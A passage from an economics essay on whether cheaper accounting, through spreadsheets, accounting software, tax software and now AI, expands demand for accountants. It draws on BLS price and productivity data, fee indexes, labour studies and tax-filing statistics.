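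People's incomes rose over the same period, which also affects how much they buy. Bessen acknowledges that the plots leave this out, but reports the same decline in the elasticity in a fuller statistical analysis. The evidence still comes from only three manufactured goods, and his elasticity measures how demand responds to productivity rather than to the price buyers paid.

The cloth comparison fits some accounting services better than others. It fits tax returns poorly, because a client who has filed one doesn't need a second. Bookkeeping has a little room to grow, since a business that closes its books once a month could close them every week. Advice is most like cloth in 1820, because it is expensive and many small owners make do without a professional. But factory cloth became cheaper than homemade cloth, so people stopped weaving. AI makes a firm's advice cheaper while also improving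 what owners can do themselves, and an owner who can ask a chatbot about cash flow may never become a client.

Bessen expects that industries with a lot of unmet demand today will add jobs as they automate, even if automation comes faster than before, while other industries will lose them. Bessen cites studies consistent with this split, in which information technology raised employment in many industries and lowered it in others. Faster productivity growth should also satisfy an industry's unmet demand sooner, so a boom in advisory work might last years rather than generations, as the textile boom did.

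### What happened to accounting from 1997 to 2024

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for the industry that sells accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services. The prices below come from its *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, and the productivity figures from its *Output per Worker for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. The output row chains together the annual changes in its *Real Sectoral Output for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, where "real" means after taking out the rise in accounting prices. The last two rows give approximate figures for the whole economy.

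| | 1997 | 2012 | 2024 | Change, 1997–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting prices (2017 = 100) | 69.3 | 91.3 | 125.4 | +81% |
| Output per worker (2017 = 100) | 70.1 | 99.9 | 98.6 | +41% |
| Real output (1997 = 100) | 100 | 160 | 192 | +92% |
| Consumer prices (1997 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 195 | +95% |
| Real GDP (1997 = 100) | 100 | 141 | 187 | +87% |

Over 27 years, accounting became about 7% cheaper relative to consumer prices, but not relative to the prices of everything the economy produces, which rose by roughly 81%. The industry's output grew about as fast as the economy, and its workforce grew by about 36%. Its revenue (price times output) rose about three and a half times, almost exactly as much as GDP in current dollars.

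Any elasticity estimated from these figures depends heavily on how much demand for accounting would grow with the economy if fees didn't change. If demand grows 1% for every 1% of economic growth, output grew about 3% more than the economy explains while the real price fell 7%, so the elasticity is about 0.3. If demand grows 0.9% instead, the unexplained growth is 9% and the elasticity is a little above 1. At 1.1%, the elasticity is negative, as if clients had bought less accounting because it got cheaper. The figures can't settle this assumption to within a tenth of a point, so they can't show whether buyers respond strongly or weakly to lower prices. If the real price is measured against economy-wide prices instead of consumer prices, it didn't change, and no elasticity can be calculated.

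Splitting the period at 2012 gives some support to the view that demand is elastic. Nearly all the growth in output per worker came before then. In those 15 years the real price fell by about 8% and the industry's output grew by 60%, while the economy grew by 41%. After 2012, output per worker stopped growing, the real price held steady and the industry grew more slowly than the economy. Elastic demand could explain this pattern, but so could a change in the law. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made listed companies buy much more audit work in the first period, regardless of price.

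Comparisons of fees and volumes over time have the same problem, because the published figures combine two effects. Volume rises when accountants get faster, which lowers fees, and also when clients need more accounts, which raises them. Estimating the elasticity directly requires a change in fees that starts with sellers' costs, such as when one state puts a sales tax on accounting fees and its neighbour does not. The real price of accounting did not fall by a large amount between 1997 and 2024, so data from those years provide no direct evidence of how buyers would respond to the kind of fall that AI may now be starting to cause.

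The data through 2024 don't show an AI productivity boom. Output per worker peaked at 106.4 in 2021 and had fallen 7% by 2024. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, output per hour fell 2.7% in 2022, barely moved in 2023 and fell another 2.4% in 2024. Accounting prices rose 4.3% in 2024, faster than consumer prices, and real output fell 3.0%.

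### The price of an AI call

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) estimates demand in the AI era, but for Anthropic's model Claude rather than for accounting. It is based on a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and businesses that had built it into their own software. These businesses pay for the amount of text Claude reads and writes, so a long, complicated task costs more than a short one.

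Appel and colleagues compared otherwise similar tasks and found that a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use by businesses. On that estimate, cutting the cost of a task by 10% would increase its use by only about 3%. The comparison controls for the occupational group and for how people divide that kind of task with Claude. Without these controls, across broad groups of occupations, tasks that cost 1% more accounted for about 3% more use, because programming tasks are both expensive and very popular. They call the analysis preliminary and note that it covers how businesses spread their use across tasks, rather than how much AI they would buy if it all became cheaper.

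Anthropic's figure of 0.29 is the elasticity of demand for AI calls, and it should not be used as the elasticity of demand for accounting. Take the job that costs $550, of which $90 is AI. If the AI supplier halves its price, the job costs $505, a saving of 8%. Even if demand for accounting has an elasticity of 2, clients buy only about 19% more jobs, and the firm makes about 19% more calls. The elasticity for the calls is then about 0.25, close to Anthropic's figure, even though clients in this example respond strongly to cheaper accounting. Demand for an input should be inelastic whenever it makes up a small part of the bill.

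### Fees in 2025 and 2026

The experiment can't start until fees fall. The most current data on fees come from the producer price indexes, which track the prices US sellers receive. The table compares prices for bookkeeping by CPA firms with "final demand", the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline measure of producer prices. The bookkeeping figures come from the Bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, and the final demand figures come from its *Producer Price Indexes* (2026) and summary page.

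| | Bookkeeping by CPA firms | Final demand |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to December 2024 | +8.9% | +3.5% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | +5.2% | +3.0% |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | +3.5% | +6.5% |

Bookkeeping got more expensive in real terms in 2024 and 2025, when firms already had generative AI. It started to get cheaper only in 2026, when its real price fell by nearly 3% over the year to May. Most of that fall came from rises in other prices. Energy prices surged in the spring, with petrol up 23% in May alone, and bookkeeping uses very little energy.

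Final demand also leaves out the accounting that businesses buy, because the Bureau classes it as an input to other production. The index for services that businesses buy from each other is a fairer comparison. It rose 4.7% in the year to May, which leaves bookkeeping about 1% cheaper relative to those services. By July it was rising at 5.1% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. General inflation has stayed high since, with final demand prices up 6.5% in the year to October, or 4.9% without food, energy and trade services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. producer prices post biggest annual gain in nearly 4 years* (2026).

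The timing of bookkeeping fee increases may be more informative than the annual rate. Many firms seem to reset their fees in January, and those increases are shrinking. The index rose 4.2% in January 2024, 2.0% in January 2025 and 0.6% in January 2026, although a 1.9% rise in October 2025 may have brought part of the last increase forward. If firms just hadn't caught up with 2026 inflation, they should ask for a large increase in January 2027. Another tiny increase would suggest that something is holding fees down, and AI would be one of the likeliest causes.

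The index for tax preparation fees in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* was 141.3 in both May and September 2026, while final demand prices rose by about 1.7%. That doesn't prove much, since preparers appear to set their fees once a year, before tax season starts. The bureau's seasonally unadjusted index rose 3.2% in December 2025 and less than 1% over the next three months.

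The price index for accounting services as a whole fell 1.7% in nominal terms between February and May 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, while final demand prices rose 2.4%. The components make it doubtful that AI has started to push prices down. The Bureau's figures show that audit fees in May were within half a per cent of their January level and that bookkeeping fees rose. Prices for a group that includes billing and review work fell 4.2% in April, then stayed flat in May. Savings from AI would more likely spread through fees gradually, and one abrupt drop looks like a few large sellers changing their prices. The Bureau also revises each month's figures for four months afterwards.

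### How a halved fee can look like a rise

Even a large fall in fees might not appear in these indexes. A price index has to follow the same product from month to month, but no two tax reports are the same, so a firm may have to estimate what last year's job would cost today. Suppose it multiplies last year's hours by this year's rate. In the earlier example of a $3,400 tax report, AI cut the work from 20 hours to 10. If the firm also raises its rate from $170 to $180, the client pays $1,800, which is 47% less. But the estimate still uses 20 hours, so it comes to $3,600, a rise of 6%.

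The error also distorts measured output and productivity, because statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by its price index. If the index mistakenly shows a 6% rise, revenue of $1,800 becomes about $1,700 at the old prices. Measured output therefore halves, although the client received the same report. Hours have also halved, so measured output per hour stays the same when it has actually doubled. If many firms estimated prices this way, AI could transform the profession while official statistics showed falling output and flat productivity.

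A price index may miss an effective price cut when an accountant uses the saved hours to do better work for the same fee, or an effective price rise when a firm charges the same fee but skimps on review. The indexes also cover only the services that firms still sell, so they miss the 90% saving when a business owner replaces a $500-a-month bookkeeper with $50-a-month software.

Errors like these also bias any elasticity estimated from the series. If the index overstates the rise in prices by one percentage point, it understates the growth in output by one point. The error moves measured prices and output in opposite directions by the same percentage, which pushes the estimate towards 1 regardless of how clients respond to prices.

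This kind of error could explain the fall in measured output and output per hour in 2024, but so could an ordinary bad year. In 2013, long before firms had generative AI, output fell 4.2% and output per hour fell 7.2%.

Revenue and hours are safer measures to watch because they don't require a price index. In 2024, the accounting industry's revenue grew by only about 1%, while GDP in current dollars grew by about 5%, and its hours fell by roughly 0.5%. This was a weak year for an industry whose revenue had kept pace with the economy since 1997. Falling fees per job could explain this if demand is inelastic. But the weakness may be temporary, as it was in 2013, when revenue fell by nearly 3% before rising by about 6% the next year.

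## Spreadsheets and accounting software: fewer clerks, more accountants

Slok and Maksymov both point to spreadsheets when they argue that cheaper accounting leads to more accountants. A spreadsheet was once a sheet of paper ruled into a grid, and accountants sometimes taped several together. According to *Episode 606* (2017), WUSF's page for an episode of the public-radio podcast Planet Money, filling one in by hand could take days. Changes were the worst part because each cell fed a total that often fed a larger sheet, so revising one figure could take a whole day of erasing and re-adding.

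In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, imagined a blackboard that would recalculate itself. He and a programmer friend, Bob Frankston, turned the idea into VisiCalc, which went on sale for the Apple II personal computer on 17 October 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 overtook it within a few years, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Microsoft's Excel later overtook Lotus 1-2-3.

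Levy (1984), in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, interviewed Don Jackson, a CPA in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, most of them small businesses. If a client wanted to see a billing plan with an interest rate of 18% instead of 15%, Jackson had to redo the sheet on a hand calculator, and an employee then checked every figure. The job took 20 hours by hand and 15 minutes with a spreadsheet. A computer and a copy of Lotus 1-2-3 cost about $3,500 in 1984, so if Jackson's time saved was worth $20 an hour, nine such jobs would pay for them.

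Cutting a recalculation from 20 hours to 15 minutes is an 80-fold productivity gain, so Jackson's hours on recalculation would have stayed the same only if clients had asked for 80 times as many.

### What clients did with cheap arithmetic

Clients did ask for many more calculations once accountants had spreadsheets. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, was VisiCalc's first registered owner. He told Goldstein, in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, that clients could play "the what-if game", asking what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more.

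One of Sneider's clients was deciding whether to pay $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. According to Levy, they built a spreadsheet model that let them add a production line, change the mortgage rate or raise wages and see the effect at once. On paper, each variation might have taken a day, and few clients would have paid for more than two or three. With the model, even the fiftieth variation cost almost nothing. The client decided not to buy the factory.

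Clients were therefore buying a service they had rarely bought before, and accountants spent their time building the model and interpreting the results. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have guessed now "feel obligated to run the numbers". Companies that had relied on quarterly figures started compiling figures monthly, weekly or even daily.

Clients also learned to do the work themselves. The chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurer, wanted information that the company's experts were struggling to produce. He took an Apple computer home for the weekend and had the information by Monday. A restaurant owner ran fifteen scenarios for a renovation on his computer. In 1978, someone would have been paid to answer questions like these, if anyone had asked them.

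### Testing the Planet Money count

According to the BBC, Planet Money found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The BBC's explanation is that calculation became cheaper and more powerful, so demand rose.

Census data show that the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell by about 510,000, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018 (Autor and Thompson, 2025, *Expertise*). The number of full-time clerks fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 1,004,000 in 2004, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a table of official survey data. Comparing the 1980 census figure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1.6 million clerks' jobs in 2024 would wrongly suggest that little had changed, because the Bureau's figure includes part-time and second jobs and isn't comparable with any of these counts. Someone who keeps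 the books for two small firms can hold two of those jobs but counts as one person in the census.

The growth in accountants is less certain. Maksymov's claim that their number quadrupled between 1980 and 2022 conflicts with Planet Money's count. The country now has about 1.6 million accountants, so Planet Money's increase of 600,000 implies roughly 1 million in 1980, while a quadrupling implies 400,000. The two counts must define "accountant" differently.

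The choice of figures matters a lot for the Jevons argument. If the number of accountants rose from 1 million to 1.6 million, it grew by about 60%, slightly faster than total US employment, which grew by about half, and much more slowly than the economy, which grew about two and a half times. If the number quadrupled, it outgrew both.

Job titles make the count even less reliable, because a business that renames its bookkeeper a "staff accountant" reduces the number of clerks by one and raises the number of accountants by one. If 200,000 of the changes in Planet Money's figures were renamings, the real loss of clerks would be 200,000 and the real gain in accountants 400,000.

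Adding the two occupations together avoids the problem, because a change of job title doesn't alter the combined total. On Planet Money's figures and the 1980 census count of clerks, that total rose from about 2.6 million to 2.8 million, or 8%, while overall employment rose by half. On Maksymov's figures, it rose by about a third by 2022, while overall employment rose by nearly 60%. Either way, the number of clerks and accountants grew, but more slowly than the workforce. Payroll grew faster than headcount because better-paid accountants made up a growing share of the total. Still, this is weak support for the idea that cheaper accounting draws in more labour than it saves.

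Companies hired some of the new accountants because of laws Congress had passed. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act added much more work in 2002. Companies would have needed people for this work even without spreadsheets, though spreadsheets surely made it cheaper to comply.

Accounting packages, rather than spreadsheets, probably replaced most of the clerks. Spreadsheets are a great help in compiling tables, but these packages took over most of the work of posting transactions and matching them to the bank statement, first on large computers and later in products such as QuickBooks.

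The BBC's explanation depends on accounting having become cheaper for clients, but neither the BBC nor Goldstein reports what clients paid before and after VisiCalc. The Bureau's price figures quoted earlier begin in 1997, eighteen years after VisiCalc's release. Levy tells one story that bears on fees, about an accountant who finished a rush job on a spreadsheet in an hour or two, left it on the desk for two days, then sent it to the client by courier and won praise for working overtime. This accountant passed on none of the saving, at least at first. Without fee data, nobody can calculate an elasticity from the spreadsheet years, and the extra demand may have come from better service as much as from lower prices.

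### Measuring how expert a job is

Autor and Thompson studied why automation lowered pay in some occupations and raised it in others. Software took over many of the tasks of both accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks, who count, check and record goods, but the outcomes for the two occupations were nearly opposite. The last row of the table shows employment multiplied by hourly pay, assuming average hours didn't change.

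| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounting clerks:** employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| **Inventory clerks:** employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| **Total pay:** accounting clerks / inventory clerks | | | −5% / +139% |

Their explanation is that the effect on pay depended on which tasks the software took over. For accounting clerks, it mostly took over simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work was solving problems and making decisions, which fewer people could do, so employers paid more for it. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anyone could do that work, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

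To test this on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a score for how much expertise a task takes. They used the words in the US government's own job descriptions, one set from 1977 and another from 2018. People in a trade develop short words for things they discuss all day, and outsiders seldom meet those words. A task that takes rare, specialised words to describe therefore probably takes training too. They scored each word with an index built from school and college reading matter:

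10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is how often a word occurs per million words, reduced for words that appear mostly in a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract each score from 100 so that rarer words score higher. They also adjust for words such as "mop", which are rare in textbooks but familiar to ten-year-olds. They then average the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation.

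The method scores some managers too low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases about plans and efficiency. But the scores alone account for about a third of the differences in average pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018, and they still predict pay among occupations with similar levels of education.

To find which tasks had disappeared, Autor and Thompson had to compare 1977 and 2018 descriptions that rarely use the same wording. They used a language model to convert each task into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for tasks with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added.

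For example, about 13% of file clerks' 1977 tasks disappeared, including operating a keypunch, a machine that punched data into cards. These tasks scored 1.77 points below the occupation's average for expertise, where a point is one standard deviation across occupations. Losing them raised the average by 0.13 × 1.77, or about 0.23 points. New tasks, such as typing data into a computer, made up 5% of the 2018 list and scored 5.3 points below the average, which lowered it by about 0.28 points. Overall, the job came to need slightly less expertise.

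Across all the occupations, a one-point rise in expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay. When the number of tasks stayed the same, a rise of a tenth of a point in expertise was associated with about 5% lower employment. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 14% higher employment and 3% higher pay.

### How far the explanation goes

Real pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same years, so the clerks' 39% raise was a gain of roughly 10% relative to the average worker.

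Some of the rest may come from lower-paid clerks losing their jobs, which raises the average pay of those who remain. Suppose five clerks earn $10 an hour and five earn $16, for an average of $13. If software replaces three of the $10 clerks, the average rises about 10%, to $14.30, although nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson suspect that average pay rose both because of this change in who does the job and because those who stayed were paid more, but they can't confidently separate the two effects with their data.

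They also acknowledge a rival explanation for the fall in employment: businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for every occupation's work is elastic, which is the point in dispute for bookkeeping. Saturated demand can't fully explain the fall, though, because weak demand lowers pay and hours together in the labour supply formula used earlier, and the clerks' pay went up.

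The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on pay. In their most careful test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise score would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, then checked whether that change predicted later pay and employment. It predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They dropped these because their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do. But those four may be the most relevant cases for bookkeeping and AI, because if software can do nearly all of a job, few people benefit from the scarcity of the remaining expertise.

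### If AI takes the expert tasks

Earlier software automated the posting of entries but left the judgement to accountants. Generative AI can also read a lease, look up the tax rules and propose a treatment, which accountants spend years learning to do. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson compares this kind of automation to what satellite navigation did to taxi drivers. Drivers used to earn a premium for knowing the streets. Navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, so far more people could drive taxis and pay fell.

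If AI gets the doubtful items on a tax return right, clients would pay less because the job would take fewer hours and someone with a lower hourly rate could do it.

Whether the number of accounting jobs would grow, as the number of inventory clerk jobs did, depends on demand. A growing economy had many more goods to count and stock. The number of tax returns can't grow that much, so easier entry into tax work could lower pay without adding jobs.

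Auditors have some protection, because licences to sign audit reports would remain scarce even if auditing skills became common. Most states do not require such a licence to prepare tax returns.

Early evidence on jobs looks more like what happened to accounting clerks than what happened to inventory clerks. Companies that hire people with both accounting and AI skills reduce their demand for traditional accounting staff, according to research described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession*.

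### Why students turned to finance

Employers have complained for years that they can't find enough accountants. The usual explanations concern supply: the work is dull, the pay is low and the licence takes too long to earn. Fortune (2024) pointed to the "150-hour rule", which in effect requires five years of college for a CPA licence, and to better pay on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley.

Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024) offer an explanation based on demand in *Technological Investment and Accounting*. They combined census survey data from 2009 to 2019 on about 660,000 people with business degrees with official figures on each industry's software spending. In an industry where software spending grew by the typical 11% a year, employment of accounting majors rose by 0.8%, compared with about 1.8% for other business majors and 2.4% for finance majors.

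Slow job growth could mean that employers wanted fewer accountants or that fewer were available. Pay helps to tell the two apart, because a shortage should push it up and weak demand should hold it down. Friedman and colleagues found that as software spending rose, finance majors' pay rose, while accounting majors' pay stayed flat or slipped slightly. The pattern held among people in the same state and year, who faced the same licensing rules. It also held between accounting and finance majors in the same industry and year, so a boom in one industry doesn't explain it.

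Software helped some accountants. An 11% rise in spending on off-the-shelf software was associated with about 1.5% higher pay for accounting majors with a minor in a technical subject, who made up about 2% of all the accounting majors. The oldest quarter of accounting majors fared worse.

The spreadsheet created demand for people who could explore scenarios, but many of those jobs were in finance, as the BBC notes. Accounting majors fell from 22% of business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. The median accounting major earned about $5,000 less than the median finance major in 2009 and $17,000 less in 2021. Friedman and colleagues also found that when the pay gap widened in a state, fewer of its students chose accounting in the following years.

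The study's measure of software spending covers every kind of software, and industries that buy a lot of it may differ in other ways that favour finance majors. The study also ends before generative AI.

### The shortage and the fee

UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found the number of accountants had fallen by 340,000 in five years, to 1.6 million. Here too the count depends on the survey, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own job totals rose over roughly the same period, from about 1.4 million in 2019 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024.

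If the loss was as large as Bloomberg's figure, each remaining accountant would have to produce about 21% more to do the same work. That is within the 15–30% gains found in most workplace experiments with AI. AI may therefore first allow firms that are short of staff to stop turning clients away, and fees would rise more slowly but not fall.

A shortage of accountants raises fees mainly by raising pay, and there is little sign of that. Accountants' median pay rose 2.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, while CPA firms' bookkeeping fees rose 5.2% over 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review's reading of the research, employers would rather rely on better software than pay more for junior staff. If so, the shortage is partly one of people willing to work for the pay on offer. Firms may still have used the shortage as a reason to raise fees.

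### Graduates, candidates and licences

The number of accounting graduates is still low. Schools awarded 55,152 bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 2023–24, 6.6% fewer than the year before, when the total had already fallen 9.6% (Journal of Accountancy, *The accounting graduate pipeline*). *New 20-Year Low in College Accounting Graduates* (CPA Trendlines, 2025) puts the fall over a decade at about 17%. Master's degrees fell fastest, by 15% in the latest year (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025).

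Friedman and colleagues warned in 2024 that the decline in accounting enrolment might continue unless accounting education changed, but enrolment has since risen. The AICPA's *U.S. Accounting Undergraduate Enrollment Continues to Outpace Growth Rate for Business Majors* (2026) counts 281,992 accounting undergraduates in spring 2026, up 5.7% in a year. Accounting enrolment at four-year programmes grew by 8.9%, its third annual rise in a row, while enrolment across all subjects grew by 1.3%.

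The number of people taking the CPA exam shows a similar turn, though a change of format makes the yearly figures erratic. New candidates peaked at 49,597 in 2016. In 2023, 42,626 hurried to start before the format changed, and only 28,082 started in 2024. In 2025 there were more first-time candidates than in any year since 2018 except 2023. The Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting education* reports that more than 87,000 people sat the exam in 2025.

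The licence is also getting easier to obtain. In January 2025 Ohio became the first state to enact a law letting candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work experience, and many other states have followed. Friedman and colleagues doubt that relaxing the 150-hour rule alone can reverse the decline, because it doesn't address pay.

Students who enrolled between 2024 and 2026 will mostly look for work between 2028 and 2030, and their prospects depend on how many trainees firms still want. Three-quarters of the accounting firms that answered an AICPA survey expected to hire at least as many graduates in 2025 as in 2024, but the response rate was too low for the result to be reliable. *Is accounting’s effort to revive the CPA credential and its value*, from the trade site CFO, reports that the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, have trimmed their campus recruiting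 while automation takes over first-year work. If that continues, larger classes will compete for fewer starting jobs, which would hold down junior pay and make it easier for firms to cut fees.

The small accounting classes of the early 2020s will supply the managers and partners of the mid-2030s, and firms that hire few trainees now will have even fewer senior staff. If AI still can't review the difficult items and take responsibility for them by then, the people who can will be scarce, and the part of the fee that covers their work could rise even as the rest falls.

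## Tax preparation: software sold to the client

Tax software was sold directly to taxpayers, whereas spreadsheets and accounting packages went mostly to people who kept books for a living. TurboTax, the best-known program, came out in the mid-1980s and has belonged to the software company Intuit since 1993. It asks the user plain questions, puts the answers on the right lines of Form 1040 (the main US income tax return), does the arithmetic and checks for missing information. The household still spends an evening on the return and is responsible for any mistakes, but it doesn't pay a preparer.

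The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began accepting electronic returns in 1986 in a trial with a few preparers, and extended the system nationwide in 1990. At first, professionals sent nearly all of these returns. Once people could file electronically from home, they could use software to turn a wage slip into a filed return without mailing anything.

Most filers still pay a preparer. Paid preparers handled roughly half of individual returns in the late 1980s and around 60% in the mid-2000s, so their share grew while tax software spread. Their share has since fallen somewhat. The table uses the IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026).

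| Returns filed electronically by early May | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tax professionals | 74.4 million | 74.7 million | +0.3% |
| By taxpayers themselves | 64.5 million | 65.6 million | +1.7% |
| Professionals' share | 53.6% | 53.3% | |

Professionals' share of electronic returns fell by a third of a percentage point in a year, and the real loss may be smaller. The IRS received 1.3 million more electronic returns but 1.1 million fewer returns in total, so paper returns fell from about 5.8 million to 3.4 million. Many of the extra self-prepared returns probably came from people who used to file on paper. The count also stops in early May, so it misses people who file later on an extension, who tend to have complicated returns and use a professional. According to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), the IRS processed almost 162.8 million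 individual returns in its 2025 fiscal year, about 18 million more than had arrived by early May 2025.

### Thirty-five years of rising fees

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats firms that mainly prepare tax returns as their own industry, from H&R Block, the largest chain, to one-person storefronts. It classifies CPA firms separately, even when they do the same work.

Each index equals 100 in 2017, so only the ratio between two years is meaningful. The price index rose from 23.6 in 1987 to 123.0 in 2022, a factor of 5.2, so work that cost $50 in 1987 cost about $260 in 2022. Over the same period, output per hour rose 39%, from 80.8 to 112.1. The hours index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2025), which includes owners and unpaid relatives as well as employees, rose 42%, from 68.7 to 97.4. Total output therefore about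 doubled (1.39 × 1.42).

| | 1987 | 2006 | 2022 | 2022 as a multiple of 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price index (2017 = 100) | 23.6 | 65.2 | 123.0 | 5.2 |
| Consumer prices (1987 = 100) | 100 | 177 | 258 | 2.6 |
| Output per hour (2017 = 100) | 80.8 | 87.8 | 112.1 | 1.4 |
| Hours worked (2017 = 100) | 68.7 | 116.2 | 97.4 | 1.4 |
| Output (1987 = 100) | 100 | 184 | 197 | 2.0 |
| Revenue (1987 = 100) | 100 | 507 | 1,023 | 10.2 |

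On these figures, the real price of paid tax preparation doubled as cheap software spread to tens of millions of homes. Revenue rose tenfold, while GDP in current dollars rose a little over fivefold.

Software seems to have slowed the tax preparation industry's growth. Up to 2006 the industry's output grew by 84% and its hours by 69%. Over the next 16 years output grew by only 7% and hours fell by 16%, although the country's taxpayers were filing about a sixth more returns by the end. The likeliest reason is home filing, which was spreading quickly in those years. Even so, the industry's price index rose another 89%, against 45% for consumer prices.

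Employment held up better than hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026) shows that jobs rose by 66% between 1987 and 2022, so average hours per job fell, as one would expect in an industry that hires seasonally. The jobs index then rose from 99.1 in 2022 to 110.8 in 2025, its highest since 2008.

### Why cheap software did not pull fees down

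Preparers also had software, but it did not make them fast enough to force their fees down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their output per hour at 108.7 in 1994, nearly as high as in 2022, though the series jumps by more than 10% in some years, so single-year figures are unreliable. Slow productivity growth leads to Baumol's cost disease. Average hourly pay in the private economy roughly tripled between 1987 and 2022, while preparers' output per hour rose 39%. Dividing pay by output per hour (P = w/A) gives a fee about 2.2 times its 1987 level, which is less than general inflation and well below the 5.2 times shown by the price index.

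An error in the price index can't explain that gap, because revenue per hour worked, which doesn't depend on the index, rose about sevenfold while pay in general tripled. Either preparers' pay rose much faster than other people's, or a growing share of the fee went to rent, advertising, software and profit.

Some of it could be a change in who still pays a professional, if people with one wage slip moved to software and people with rental income stayed. Harder returns need better-paid staff. Filing dates fit this explanation. Early filers tend to have simple returns and a refund coming, and by 20 February 2026 the IRS had received 23.6 million self-prepared electronic returns against 17.8 million from professionals. Professionals sent 57% of the returns that arrived between then and early May.

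This effect is limited, however. A National Society of Accountants survey reported in January 2017 found an average fee of $176 for a simple federal and state return and about $273 for one with itemised deductions, which the filer lists one by one (The Trusted Professional, *Average Fee for 1040 Prep Reaches $176*). Suppose a preparer has 60 simple clients and 40 who itemise, so the average fee is $215. If half the simple clients leave, the average rises 8% to $231. If all of them leave, it rises 27% to $273. Returns with business or rental income cost more, so the true effect could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to double the real price.

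Congress also made the work harder. WICPA reports that roughly 45% of returns in the 2026 season claimed at least one of the new tax breaks for tips, overtime, car loan interest and older people, and each one brings questions about who qualifies. An earlier change that made returns simpler serves as a rough experiment. In December 2017 Congress nearly doubled the standard deduction, the flat amount that a filer can subtract instead of itemising, and the share of filers who itemise fell from about three in ten to one in ten. Preparers first handled the simpler returns in the 2019 season, when the price index rose 1.7%, the smallest rise in the series. So complexity does seem to push fees up, but fees still didn't fall when a large number of returns got easier, and the industry's hours rose by almost 3%.

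Clients may be paying for confidence more than for form-filling. Intuit sells TurboTax as software alone and, as TurboTax Live, with a human expert. Its *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) put TurboTax Live's customer growth at 38% in the year to July 2026. More than three-quarters of the added customers had been doing their own returns with TurboTax, so they already had cheap automation and chose to pay extra for a person.

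Insurance against mistakes is a small part of what clients pay for. H&R Block promises to reimburse clients for penalties and interest caused by its own errors. In its *Q3 FY2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), the company estimated its liability under this guarantee at $12.4 million, about half a cent for each dollar it earns from assisted returns in a year. Clients who pay a few hundred dollars are mostly paying to avoid doing their taxes and worrying about them.

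A wish for reassurance explains why people pay, but people wanted reassurance in 1987 too. It helps to explain the *rise* only in combination with the software. The clients who left first were presumably those who cared most about price, which left preparers with clients who cared less. A firm with some power over its fee makes the most profit by charging

P = c × e / (e − 1)

where c is the cost of one more return and e is the firm's own elasticity. If a return costs $100 to produce and e is 3, the best fee is $150. If the bargain hunters go and e drops to 2, the best fee is $200. The fee rises by a third with no change in cost. Today's accounts leave room for a mark-up of this kind. Wages for H&R Block's field staff came to about 39% of its assisted revenue in the year to June 2026. The average profit margin of tax and accounting firms in 2025 was above 30%, according to Thomson Reuters'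 *2026 State of Tax Professionals Report* (2026), though in small firms that margin often includes the owner's pay.

### What a return costs

The price index may instead overstate price increases, because it counts some of the extra charge for harder work as a price increase. Surveys of the price of one fixed kind of return can help check this.

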